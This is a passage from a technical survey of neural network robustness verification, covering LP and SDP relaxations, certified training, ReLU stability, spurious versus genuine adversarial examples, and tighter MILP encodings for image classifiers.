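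They also measured how the LP's bound changes with depth, using networks with random, normally distributed weights, five inputs, five outputs and up to six intermediate layers of ten neurons each. For comparison, they solved a semidefinite program (SDP), a more expensive relaxation that keeps some of the relationships between neurons which the LP drops. Both methods give upper bounds on the same maximum:

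| Intermediate layers | LP bound | SDP bound | LP bound ÷ SDP bound | Improvement in LP bound from one cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 4.70 | 2.2 | 30.79% |
| 2 | 46.29 | 2.42 | 19 | 3.03% |
| 3 | 626.96 | 36.29 | 17 | 0.00% |
| 4 | 5,229.32 | 179.79 | 29 | 0.00% |
| 5 | 37,625.91 | 628.78 | 60 | 0.00% |
| 6 | 326,743.55 | 3,245.41 | 101 | 0.00% |

The real maximum cannot exceed the SDP bound, so with six layers at least 99% of the LP bound is relaxation error. Part of the LP bound's growth with depth is real, since random weights of this size can also amplify actual changes in the input. The ratio of the LP bound to the SDP bound is better evidence that the error compounds, although it does not rise with every increase in depth. The cut loses its effect because it corrects the relaxation of only one neuron in the first layer and leaves the triangle relaxations in all later layers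 unchanged. These experiments also chose that neuron using a partly random proxy for its actual effect on the output. Training changes the weights, so a trained network may behave quite differently from these random ones.

### Measuring sensitivity through a relaxation

The width of an output's range, its maximum minus its minimum over the permitted inputs, is a natural measure of sensitivity. A relaxation never underestimates this width, so a small relaxed width proves that the output is insensitive, but a large one may come mostly from relaxation error. One network can therefore have a larger relaxed width than another without being more sensitive.

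*Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) measures a network's sensitivity by the volume of a box that contains every output the network can produce for inputs near a given example. The volume is the product of the widths of all the outputs. To compute it quickly, the paper uses the dual of the relaxed LP without searching for its best solution, which makes the box somewhat larger.

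The box's volume is the product of the output widths, so errors in the widths multiply too. If a relaxation doubles the width of each of ten outputs, the volume is 1,024 times too large. If one output is constant, the real volume is 0 however much the others vary, but a false width like the one in the constant network makes the relaxed volume positive. The box also doesn't capture how outputs move together, so adding the same varying quantity to every output can make the box bigger without changing any prediction.

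To measure the overestimate, Wang and colleagues computed the tight box with Reluplex, the exact solver of Katz and colleagues, for close to 200 networks, each at a different local minimum of the training loss. The relative difference was fairly small for most networks, but for a few the relaxed volume was far too large. A user who has only the relaxed volume cannot tell those few from networks that really are sensitive.

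The researchers then added the relaxed volume to the training loss as a penalty. On an MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers, this volume fell from 4.58 × 10¹² to 5.53 × 10³. These are the volumes of ten-dimensional cubes with sides of about 18 and 2.4. The share of test images for which a relaxation could not rule out an adversarial example fell from 96.55% to 12.62%, while the classification error rose from 0.92% to 2.26%. The new network has much stronger guarantees, but these figures do not show how much less sensitive it is, because training against a relaxed measure can reduce the real sensitivity, the relaxation error or both.

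The same difficulty arises when sensitivity is measured across all inputs rather than near one example. A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L·d. Global robustness limits how much the outputs for any two nearby inputs may differ. An obvious way to check either is to encode two copies of the network, require their inputs to be close, and maximise the difference between their outputs.

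The relaxed encoding allows several outputs for one input, so it no longer describes a function. With two relaxed copies of the constant network, the solver can set x = 0 in both, then choose z = 0.5 in one and z = −0.5 in the other. The outputs differ by 1 although the inputs are identical, so no finite Lipschitz constant fits the relaxed problem.

A verifier can avoid this by bounding the change in each neuron's output, since a ReLU never enlarges the difference between two pre-activations. If x rises by d in the constant network, y₁ rises by some amount between 0 and d, y₂ falls by some amount between 0 and d, and y₃ rises by exactly d. If the verifier treats the first two amounts as independent, z can change by anything from −d to d, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 1. The real constant is 0, because the rise in y₁ and the fall in y₂ always add up to d. This bound is finite, but multiplying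 the second layer's weights by k still multiplies it by k.

### Why tighter relaxations can train worse networks

At each step, certified training uses a relaxation to bound the worst outputs that the permitted perturbations can cause, then adjusts the weights to improve that bound. Training with interval arithmetic, the loosest of the common methods, often produces the networks with the highest certified robustness, which is the share of examples that the relaxation can prove robust. This is surprising because a tighter relaxation would be expected to help, since it approximates the network more accurately.

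In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trace this to how each relaxation's bounds respond to changes in the weights. They use "sensitivity" for a property of the relaxation, how complicated the computed bound is as a function of the first layer's weights, rather than for the network's response to its inputs.

The table compares five relaxations. IBP is interval arithmetic. hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons and exact equations for stable ones. DeepZ, which is equivalent to Fast-Lin, uses parallel upper and lower lines, while CROWN chooses its lower line to minimize the area between the two. CROWN-IBP (R) computes the intermediate bounds with intervals and only the final ones with CROWN. The tightness score is the area under a curve showing how many examples each method certifies as ε grows, on one MNIST network with ordinary training. The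 last two columns give certified robustness after training with each method, at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Relaxation | Tightness score | Continuous in the weights | Sensitivity to weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | No | High | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | High | 69.8% | 22.8% |
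| CROWN | 3.36 | No | High | 70.2% | Out of memory |

IBP had the best result in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, where CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1% and IBP reached 40.4%.

If training always found the best weights, a strictly tighter relaxation would never do worse than a looser one, because it certifies at least as many examples with any given weights. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but did worse in all six settings, so training must be failing to find the best weights for hBox.

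Jovanović and colleagues give two reasons for this. The first is that some relaxations make the loss jump as the weights change. Suppose a network outputs max(0, x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1, where w is a trainable weight. The neuron's input z = x + w lies between w − 1 and w + 1, and its output is y = max(0, z). For w slightly below 0, CROWN uses the lower bound y ≥ 0, which gives a minimum network output of 1. For w slightly above 0, it switches to y ≥ z, and the computed minimum drops to about 0, although the true minimum is 1 in both cases. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, which doesn't reflect such a jump. hBox also has jumps, where a neuron becomes stable and an exact equation replaces its interval.

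The other reason Jovanović and colleagues give is sensitivity to the weights. DeepZ's lines have slope u/(u − l), a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights, and each later layer computes new ratios from the results. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ in a fixed direction, the final bound is piecewise a ratio of two polynomials in δ. For h hidden layers of M neurons each, they calculate that the degree can be as high as 2·3^(h−1)·M^h for DeepZ and CROWN, or 60,000 with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. For IBP and hBox it is 1. A function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. But these degrees are upper limits, and the shape of the loss also depends on the coefficients.

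The evidence is strongest for the jumps, because Jovanović and colleagues tested them separately. They widened IBP's intervals before each ReLU, either by a fixed amount or by a smaller amount that jumps as the bounds change. With a maximum widening of 1.5 on each side, the fixed version certified 77.3% of MNIST examples. The version with the most jumps certified only 11.3%, little better than the 10% expected from guessing, even though it was strictly tighter. The version with the fewest jumps certified 79.6%, so the benefit of tighter intervals outweighed the harm from a few jumps. The evidence for sensitivity comes more from DeepZ, which has no jumps and still trains poorly, but DeepZ also differs from IBP in other ways.

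None of the attempts to repair a tighter relaxation beat IBP, because removing the jumps or the sensitivity usually made the bounds looser or introduced a new problem. Combining relaxations works better. The full CROWN-IBP method, which trains with both CROWN-IBP (R) and IBP losses, often outperforms IBP alone.

### Training for stable neurons

Training can also reduce the relaxation error directly, by making more neurons stable. A stable neuron has no residual to pass on through the weights, and its exact equation preserves its relationship to the input, which keeps the bounds of later neurons tighter. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a penalty to the training loss for each neuron:

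−tanh(1 + u·l).

For an unstable neuron, −lu is twice the area of the triangle, so the penalty increases with that area, although Xiao and colleagues designed it as a smooth substitute for a function that only indicates whether l and u have the same sign. Because tanh flattens out, the penalty mainly affects neurons that are already close to being stable and has little effect on those with very large triangles. Its slope is close to its maximum with bounds of −0.5 and 1.5, but almost zero with bounds of −10 and 10.

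Interval arithmetic supplies the bounds l and u during training. It overestimates the number of unstable neurons, so the penalty covers every unstable neuron and some stable ones. With an improved form of interval arithmetic, the overestimate on the MNIST networks tested was below 0.4% in the first two layers and below 36.8% in the third, compared with 128.5% for the basic form.

Xiao and colleagues measured the benefit with the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on MNIST at ε = 0.1:

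| Training method | Images proved robust | Mean solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 19.00% | 2,970.43 s |
| With a penalty on large weights | 82.17% | 21.99 s |
| With small weights also set to zero | 89.13% | 11.71 s |
| With rarely useful ReLUs also removed | 91.58% | 6.43 s |
| With the stability penalty | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of one hour per image instead of two minutes. Most of the total speed-up came from making the weights sparse, which simplifies the LPs. The stability penalty then made verification about 13 times faster, and its speed-up across the experiments ranged from 4 to 13 times.

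These solving times are for an exact verifier and do not measure relaxation error. Xiao and colleagues say that their method can also reduce the error of verifiers that rely on a relaxation alone, which fits the formula for the residual. But stability does not make a network robust. If all its neurons are stable over the permitted inputs, the network is linear there and the relaxation describes it exactly, but its output can still change steeply enough to alter the prediction. Xiao and colleagues therefore combine the penalty with adversarial training, which targets the real sensitivity.

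## When a relaxed solution is a genuine adversarial example and when it is spurious

When the relaxed maximum is positive, the solver also returns the input at which it occurs. The relaxation may overestimate the maximum, so a positive value does not prove that an adversarial example exists, but the verifier can test the input by running the real network on it. This takes a small fraction of the time needed to solve the LP.

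### The forward-pass test

A relaxed solution gives a value to every variable in the encoding: the inputs, each neuron's pre-activation and output, and the indicators. The verifier keeps only the inputs, x̃, and runs the network on them, applying max(0, z) at every neuron. x̃ is a genuine adversarial example if a wrong class has the largest output, and spurious if the correct class still does.

The relaxation does not loosen the constraints on the inputs, so x̃ always lies in the permitted set. The verifier discards the other values in the relaxed solution because the network computes everything else from the pixels. It should compare the network's score for the correct class with the scores for all other classes, not only the class whose margin the LP maximised, because an input that the network assigns to a third class is also an adversarial example.

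A verifier that solves the relaxed problem and then runs this test can reach three verdicts:

- The relaxed maximum is negative for every wrong class. The network is robust, and there is no candidate to test.
- A relaxed maximum is positive and the forward pass confirms the candidate. The network is not robust, and x̃ proves it.
- A relaxed maximum is positive but the forward pass refutes the candidate. The query is undecided.

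*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) calls the last outcome a false alarm. Branch and bound handles it by splitting the problem.

A refuted candidate x̃ still helps bound the true maximum margin, which is at least the real network's margin at x̃ and at most the relaxed maximum. The query remains undecided because zero lies between these two bounds.

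### One relaxed solution, different verdicts

Take an input x between −1 and 1, and suppose that the wrong class wins if

s(x) = max(0, x + 0.5) − max(0, 2x) − t

is positive, where t is a constant. The first neuron has bounds of −0.5 and 1.5, so its relaxed output can be as large as 0.75(x + 1). The second has bounds of −2 and 2, but its weight is negative, so the LP sets it to its correct value. The relaxed margin is therefore

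0.75(x + 1) − max(0, 2x) − t,

which rises until x = 0 and falls after it. Its maximum is 0.75 − t. At that point the first neuron outputs 0.75 instead of 0.5, with a = 0.5. The real margin also peaks at x = 0, where it is 0.5 − t.

With t = 0.6, the relaxed margin is 0.15 and the true margin is −0.1, so x = 0 is a spurious adversarial example. Lowering t to 0.4 raises the relaxed margin to 0.35 and the true margin to 0.1, so the same input becomes genuine. The neurons keep the same values, including the wrong value for the first neuron.

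We now add −0.7x to the margin and return to t = 0.6. (A third neuron that is always on, such as max(0, x + 1), can supply this term.) The relaxed margin still rises until x = 0, though with a slope of only 0.05, so the LP returns x = 0 again. The new term is zero there, so the candidate is still spurious. But at x = −1 both original neurons output 0 and the margin is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so x = −1 is a genuine adversarial example.

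| Margin | Relaxed maximum | True margin at x = 0 | True maximum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.8 | −0.05 | −0.3 | −0.3 | Robust |
| t = 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.1 | Undecided |
| t = 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Not robust |
| t = 0.6, with −0.7x added | 0.15 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Undecided |

The verifier cannot distinguish the two undecided rows because it computes the relaxed maximum and the true margin at x = 0, but not the true maximum. Since one network is robust and the other is not, a refuted candidate is no evidence of robustness beyond the single input tested.

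The last row also shows that the LP can return a useless input even when its bound is accurate. The relaxed maximum there is only 0.05 above the true one, compared with 0.25 in the other rows, but the LP's input is far from every genuine example.

### What the residuals can show

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses the residuals to record where a relaxed solution departs from the real network. It defines each residual as an absolute value, r = |y − max(0, z)|, and the violation set V as the unstable neurons with r > 0. The absolute value makes no difference for the triangle relaxation, which never allows y below max(0, z), but it matters for the relaxations that are faster to compute and have only one lower line, because they can allow such values.

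If V is empty and the relaxed margin is positive, the candidate is a genuine adversarial example. The first layer computes its pre-activations exactly from x̃. Since there are no residuals, its outputs are also exact, and the same holds for each later layer through to the final outputs. The relaxed margin therefore equals the network's real margin at x̃. If this margin is also the relaxed maximum, it is the true maximum, because the true maximum can never exceed the relaxed one.

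Branch and bound is complete because, once it has fixed every unstable neuron as on or off, no residuals remain, so any candidate it finds is genuine.

Gokavarapu's algorithm has a separate branch for solutions that have an empty violation set but fail the forward pass. In exact arithmetic, the algorithm can never reach this branch, because the query already constrains solutions to violate the requirement, and the real network also violates it when the violation set is empty. Only solver tolerances or rounding could produce such a case.

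A non-empty violation set settles nothing. In the worked example, V contains the first neuron, with a residual of 0.25, both when the candidate is genuine and when it is spurious. What matters is whether the margin is large enough to absorb the error. For a network with one hidden layer, the true margin at x̃ is

relaxed margin − Σ cᵢrᵢ,

where cᵢ is neuron i's weight in the margin. With t = 0.4, the relaxed margin of 0.35 exceeds the error of 0.25. With t = 0.6, it is only 0.15.

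The worst-case bound from the previous section can show that a candidate is genuine without a forward pass. A candidate is genuine if its relaxed margin is larger than the sum, over the neurons with positive weights, of each neuron's weight times its peak residual. In the example this sum is 0.375, so every candidate with t below 0.375 is genuine. The candidate at t = 0.4 is also genuine, but the bound does not guarantee it.

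In deeper networks, neither the formula nor the guarantee holds, because a neuron's relaxed z can be wrong. For example, the last ReLU of the constant network can have a residual of 0 and still output 0.5 instead of 0. The forward pass accounts for the errors of every layer, so there is little reason to estimate the accumulated error in any other way.

The violation set V is more useful for deciding what to do after a candidate fails. Gokavarapu proves that encoding any neuron in V exactly excludes the current relaxed solution, because that neuron's z and y do not lie on the graph of the ReLU. A verifier can therefore use V to choose which neurons to split or encode exactly. The proof guarantees only that this combination of values is excluded, so the solver may return the same input x̃ with an error at a different neuron. The paper outlines an experimental protocol but reports no results,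 so it offers no evidence of how many such repeats to expect.

### Where candidates come from

An LP solver returns the maximum and the input that attains it. Verifiers that compute bounds by substitution instead of solving an LP also produce a candidate adversarial example, because their last step maximises a linear expression w·x + b over the box of inputs. The maximum is at a corner of the box, and the verifier can run the real network on that corner.

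*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares three sources of candidate counterexamples and chooses the corner. LP solvers usually run on CPUs, which would slow a verifier that bounds thousands of sub-problems at once on a GPU. A gradient attack such as projected gradient descent is fast, but when it fails, it returns an input with no violation in either the real or the relaxed network, and the paper's method needs a relaxed violation to decide what to refine. Finding the corner takes almost no extra computation because the verifier has already computed w.

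A corner can be a poor candidate because the genuine adversarial examples may all lie in the interior of the box. In the worked example with t = 0.4, they lie strictly between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1. If the verifier uses y ≥ 0 as the second neuron's lower line, the bound is 0.75(x + 1) − 0.4, which is largest at x = 1, where the true margin is −0.9. If it uses y ≥ z, the bound is 0.35 − 1.25x, which is largest at x = −1, where the true margin is −0.4. Both corners are therefore spurious. Solving the LP gives the genuine example at x = 0.

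The variant with −0.7x reverses this result. With y ≥ z, the bound is 0.15 − 1.95x, which is largest at the corner x = −1, the genuine example that the LP missed. The bound there is 2.1, far looser than the LP's 0.15. A tighter relaxation therefore gives a better bound but not always a better candidate.

It therefore makes sense to test candidates from several sources. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) evaluates the network at the inputs that attain the computed bound and also repeatedly runs a gradient-based attack with randomly chosen settings. The paper counts an image as empirically robust only if neither these checks nor a separate attack, run before branch and bound, finds an adversarial example.

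### Relaxed minimum distortion

A verifier can search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, instead of fixing the perturbation's size in advance. To find this minimum distortion, it minimises the distance from the original input, subject to the same network constraints and the requirement that the wrong class's margin be at least zero.

Relaxing the indicators adds solutions without removing any, so it cannot raise the minimum distortion. Every perturbation smaller than the relaxed minimum is therefore safe, but the true minimum may be larger. In the worked example with t = 0.4, suppose the original input is x = 1, which the network classifies correctly. As x decreases, the relaxed margin reaches zero at x = 0.28 and the true margin at x = 0.1, so the relaxed minimum distortion is 0.72 and the true one is 0.9. The relaxed solution at x = 0.28 is spurious because the true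 margin there is −0.18, which means the network still classifies the input correctly.

Searching for the nearest adversarial example is more likely to produce spurious candidates than maximising the margin. The solver returns the nearest input where the relaxed margin reaches zero, so there is no positive margin to offset the relaxation error. Unless the relaxation is exact at that input, the true margin there is negative and the candidate is spurious.

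Any genuine adversarial example gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion, while relaxations give a lower bound. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, look for close adversarial examples by optimising over linear regions, which are sets of inputs that activate the same neurons. The network is linear within each region, so this search needs no relaxation. Their attack improved on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which they regarded as the best available, in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%.

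### Starting an attack from a relaxed solution

A spurious input may still be a good starting point for a search. In *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks*, Tong, Cai and Serra (2024) solve the LP relaxation once, run the real network on x̃ and record which neurons are on. They then fix the indicators to this pattern and solve the resulting LP to find the best input in the linear region around x̃. The search steps slightly past that input into the next region and repeats until the margin stops improving. Every indicator in these later LPs is 0 or 1, so their margins match the real network's.

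In the variant with −0.7x, this walk gets stuck immediately. The real margin is −0.1 at x = 0 and falls on both sides, so moving to nearby regions does not improve it. The method therefore generates more starting points by forcing one neuron into the opposite of its last state and solving the relaxation again. It favours neurons whose relaxed indicator is far from their real state. Forcing the first neuron off requires x ≤ −0.5. The relaxed maximum is then at x = −1, which is the genuine adversarial example.

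Tong, Cai and Serra compared their method with Gurobi, a commercial solver, which they ran on the exact MILP. They used 50 MNIST images and a classifier with two layers of 500 ReLUs, limited the total change across all pixels to 5, and set a time limit of one hour. Their method's margin was at least 1% better than Gurobi's for 68% of the images, and at least 1% worse for 30%. For five images (10%), their method found an adversarial example and Gurobi did not.

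They also compared it with an earlier local search, which starts from random inputs and solves a small MILP over all the regions that touch the current input. On networks with random weights, the new method was at least 1% better in 64.4% of cases and the earlier one in 12.2%. The two methods differ in both their starting points and their local steps, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from the relaxation. The faster steps clearly mattered, since with 1,000 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons, the new method completed about 56 local searches on average in an hour, against 12 for the earlier one.

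Later work moves away from the relaxation. Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, replace the LP in each region with gradient steps, because solving even one LP per region is too slow in large networks. Their search starts from a random input and, when progress stalls, restarts from a slightly altered copy of the best input found so far. They report that it begins to outperform the other local searches as the networks grow. Their tests use networks with untrained weights, which may not behave like trained classifiers under attack.

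### Using relaxed bounds to direct an attack

An attack can also use a relaxation to decide where to search. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, search over ReLU on/off patterns instead of inputs. Their method, BaB-Attack, uses branch and bound but samples which unsettled cases to explore further, favoring those with a larger relaxed violation. A verifier normally explores the cases with the worst bounds first, which produces a wide, shallow search tree. BaB-Attack instead fixes many indicators quickly and passes the much smaller remaining problem to a MILP solver.

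BaB-Attack also keeps a pool of inputs for which the correct class scores only slightly higher than another class. Some of these inputs come from gradient attacks that start at the verifier's relaxed solutions. When a neuron has the same state, on or off, for almost all inputs in the pool, BaB-Attack fixes it in that state. It also searches around individual inputs by freeing the neurons whose states vary across the pool.

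The test images were those for which three strong attacks had found no adversarial example and α,β-CROWN had failed to prove robustness. For comparison, the researchers ran Gurobi on the exact MILP for the same images, with the same one-hour limit. The mean times exclude images that timed out.

| Network | Open images | Broken by Gurobi | Mean time | Broken by BaB-Attack | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
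| MNIST A | 47 | 20 | 66 s | 20 | 36 s |
| MNIST B | 616 | 20 | 2,210 s | 32 | 167 s |
| CIFAR-10 C | 151 | 3 | 989 s | 3 | 55 s |
| CIFAR-10 D | 265 | 1 | 867 s | 1 | 96 s |
| CIFAR-10 E | 914 | 3 | 1,852 s | 6 | 108 s |
| CIFAR-10 F | 1,207 | 9 | 938 s | 26 | 66 s |

In total, BaB-Attack found adversarial examples for 88 of 3,200 images, and Gurobi found them for 56. Genuine adversarial examples can therefore exist where gradient attacks find nothing and the relaxation is inconclusive. But BaB-Attack did not determine whether the remaining images, about 97% of the total, are robust.

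An ablation on the two MNIST networks measured how much the relaxed bounds contributed. Choosing cases at random found adversarial examples for 8 images on network A and 4 on network B. Choosing them by their bounds raised those totals to 16 and 6, and adding the search around near misses raised them to 20 and 31. The bounds helped more on network A, the smaller network, while nearly all the gain on network B came from the search around near misses. BaB-Attack is now part of α,β-CROWN, according to Zhang's conference slides, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*.

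### How often candidates are spurious

Li and colleagues report branch counts and running times but not the share of candidates that fail the forward pass, though the branch counts give some indication of it. Their algorithm splits a problem only after refuting its candidate and stops at the first genuine one, so each query produces at most one genuine candidate. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, their method needed an average of 52,884 branches per query but a median of only 4, so a few hard queries produced nearly all the spurious candidates. The share of spurious candidates across all queries must be close to 100%, but it is a poor guide to whether the first candidate of a typical query is spurious.

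Zhang, Bandara and colleagues give a small example of the same pattern, using a network with two inputs. The relaxation of the full problem violates the requirement by 2.1, but the candidate is spurious. Splitting the problem once gives a spurious candidate in each half. After the next round of splits, two of the four sub-problems are safe, one gives another spurious candidate, and one gives a genuine adversarial example with a relaxed violation of 1.4. Four of the five candidates were spurious, including the one with the largest relaxed violation.

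The size of the relaxed violation is therefore an unreliable sign of a genuine adversarial example when comparing sub-problems with different numbers of splits. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues combine it with the number of splits, reasoning that relaxation error contributes less to a violation that persists after many splits. Their verifier, Oliva, explores the sub-problems with the highest combined score first. In tests on 690 queries, it was up to 25 times faster than existing verifiers on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. The speedup was largest for queries that had a genuine adversarial example. These results support using the score to guide the search for genuine examples, but the score does not estimate how probable they are.

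### False positives in human judgement

Some researchers use "false positive" for a candidate that passes the forward-pass test, so the network does change its answer, but to one that a person would accept, for example because the altered digit now looks as much like a 6 as a 0. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, looked for such cases among adversarial examples found by α,β-CROWN, using the votes of several other classifiers in place of a person. They report rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, which match their counts for one network on each dataset; their counts for all the networks give 5.7% and 3.4%. When they checked the results for those two networks by hand, the corrected counts came to about 11.4% and 5.7%, although they state the MNIST figure as 12.86%. A tighter relaxation would not remove these cases, because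 they come from the requirement, which forbids any change of class within the ball.

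## Tighter encodings and the limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

A tighter relaxation leaves fewer queries undecided, but for given l and u no convex relaxation in z and y is tighter than the triangle. Any further improvement has to come from considering the neuron's inputs individually. The triangle uses only their weighted sum, the pre-activation z, so it sets the same limits on y for every combination of inputs with the same sum.

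### What the triangle ignores

*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Ross Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a neuron whose pre-activation is z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. (Ross Anderson is not the Anderson cited above for partitioning the input set.) The bounds are l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so the triangle's top edge is y = 0.25(x₁ + x₂). At the input (1, 0), z is −0.5 and the real output is 0, but the relaxed encoding allows y = 0.25, with a = 0.5.

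A convex relaxation can rule this out. The input (1, 0) is a corner of the box, so it is not a weighted average of other permitted inputs. The neuron's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every real combination of inputs and output, therefore contains only the real output there. In the full version of the paper, Ross Anderson and colleagues point out that y ≤ 0.5x₂ holds for every permitted input, which forces y to 0 at (1, 0). By symmetry, y ≤ 0.5x₁ also holds. These two inequalities, together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, describe the hull. The triangle's top edge is the average of the two new upper limits, while the hull's upper limit is the smaller of the two. The difference is 0.25|x₁ − x₂|, so the triangle is loosest when one input is high and the other low.

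The difference can be much larger with more inputs. In another example from the same paper, the neuron adds up an even number η of inputs, each between −γ and γ. If half are at γ and half at −γ, then z = 0 and the real output is 0. This input is again a corner of the box, so the hull allows only 0. The triangle, with z bounded by −γη and γη, allows outputs up to γη/2 at z = 0. For γ = 0.1 and 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the relaxed output can be 39.2 too high.

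Maximising one such neuron on its own would not reveal the error, because the maximum is at the corner where every input pushes z up, and the triangle is exact there. The error appears when several neurons depend on the same inputs in different ways. Take two inputs between −1 and 1 and maximise y₁ + y₂, where

y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  and  y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The true maximum is 2, at x₁ = 1. Both neurons have bounds of −2 and 2, so the triangles allow y₁ + y₂ to be as large as x₁ + 2, and the LP returns 3. But y₁ is at most 1 + x₂ because x₁ is at most 1, and y₂ is at most 1 − x₂ for the same reason. Adding these two inequalities gives the correct maximum of 2. Each inequality is part of the description of its neuron's convex hull but doesn't follow from the triangles.

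### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much a verifier loses by relying on triangles. Their "barrier" applies to every method that relaxes each activation function separately between a lower and an upper bound on its pre-activation. This includes the LP with triangles, the substitution methods Fast-Lin, DeepPoly and CROWN, and methods that work with the dual problem. Salman and colleagues prove that the best bound from the dual methods is the same whether they start from the dual of the exact problem or the dual of the relaxed one.

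The tightest bound in this class comes from an LP whose l and u values were all computed with LPs too. Adjusting the slopes of the lower lines, as Xu and colleagues do, can approach that bound but cannot improve on it. Salman and colleagues computed it by solving the LPs for l and u layer by layer, and then one LP for each wrong class. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other's bounds, so a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes could solve their LPs in parallel. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

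The table shows upper bounds on the adversarial error for some of their MNIST networks, computed with this LP and with a fast dual method that sets its variables by a simple rule. It also gives the range an exact MILP solver found for the true value, with a limit of one hour per problem.

| Network and training | ε | Exact solver | Tightest LP | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 500 ReLUs, adversarial | 0.1 | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
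| Two layers of 100, adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Two layers of 100, ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Two layers of 100, trained with a relaxation | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Two layers of 100, trained with a relaxation | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the first network, the LP improves on the fast method by about 7 percentage points but is still at least 29 points too high. That network has only one hidden layer, so interval arithmetic already gives the exact pre-activation bounds l and u, and the whole error comes from the triangles.

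In the last row, the LP is within 0.32 points of the exact answer. The barrier is therefore a serious limit for networks with ordinary or adversarial training but may hardly matter for networks trained to be easy to verify. However, the network in that row is of little practical use because it misclassifies 39% of the test images even without a perturbation.

Salman and colleagues also compared the largest perturbation that the LP could prove safe with the smallest adversarial perturbation that projected gradient descent could find. The adversarial perturbation was 1.5 to 5 times larger on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times larger on CIFAR-10. These ratios come from only ten images per dataset, and they overstate the relaxation error if the attack missed smaller adversarial perturbations.

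### One inequality for every subset of inputs

Ross Anderson and colleagues replace the big-M encoding's two upper limits on y with a family of limits that describe the hull. For each input i, let Lᵢ be the end of its range that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest and Uᵢ the end that makes it largest. Then for every subset I of the inputs,

y ≤ Σ_{i in I} wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) + (b + Σ_{i not in I} wᵢUᵢ)·a,

where b is the bias. If I contains every input, this is y ≤ z − l(1 − a). If I is empty, it is y ≤ u·a. The big-M encoding therefore keeps the two extreme members of the family and leaves out the rest.

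For the neuron z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, there are four subsets:

| Subset I | Inequality | At (1, 0) with a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | y ≤ 0.5a | y ≤ 0.25 |
| x₁ only | y ≤ x₁ − 0.5a | y ≤ 0.75 |
| x₂ only | y ≤ x₂ − 0.5a | y ≤ −0.25 |
| Both | y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5a | y ≤ 0.25 |

The third inequality contradicts y ≥ 0 unless a = 0, so both a and y must take their correct values. The encoding is "ideal", meaning that a is 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxed set. It adds one indicator per neuron and no other variables.

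A neuron with η inputs has 2^η of these inequalities, and none is redundant. A solver cannot list them all, but it can start from the big-M encoding, solve the relaxation and add only inequalities that the solution violates. Each input contributes one of two terms to the right-hand side, wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) if it is in I and wᵢUᵢa if it is not. Choosing the smaller term for each input gives the most violated inequality in time proportional to η. At (1, 0) with a = 0.5, this puts x₂ in I and leaves x₁ out, which gives the third row of the table.

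An older way to get the convex hull gives each neuron its own copy of its inputs. This avoids the exponentially many inequalities but adds many variables. For a network with 784 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons, it uses 89,384 continuous variables, while big-M uses 984.

Ross Anderson and colleagues compared the encodings on a small convolutional MNIST classifier with ε = 0.1. They ran the Gurobi solver on 100 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The averages are geometric means, adjusted so that very small values do not dominate.

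| Encoding | Average time | Average remaining gap | Problems on which it was fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M with the new inequalities | 174 s | 0.53% | 81 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 6.03% | 0 |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 s | 125.6% | 0 |
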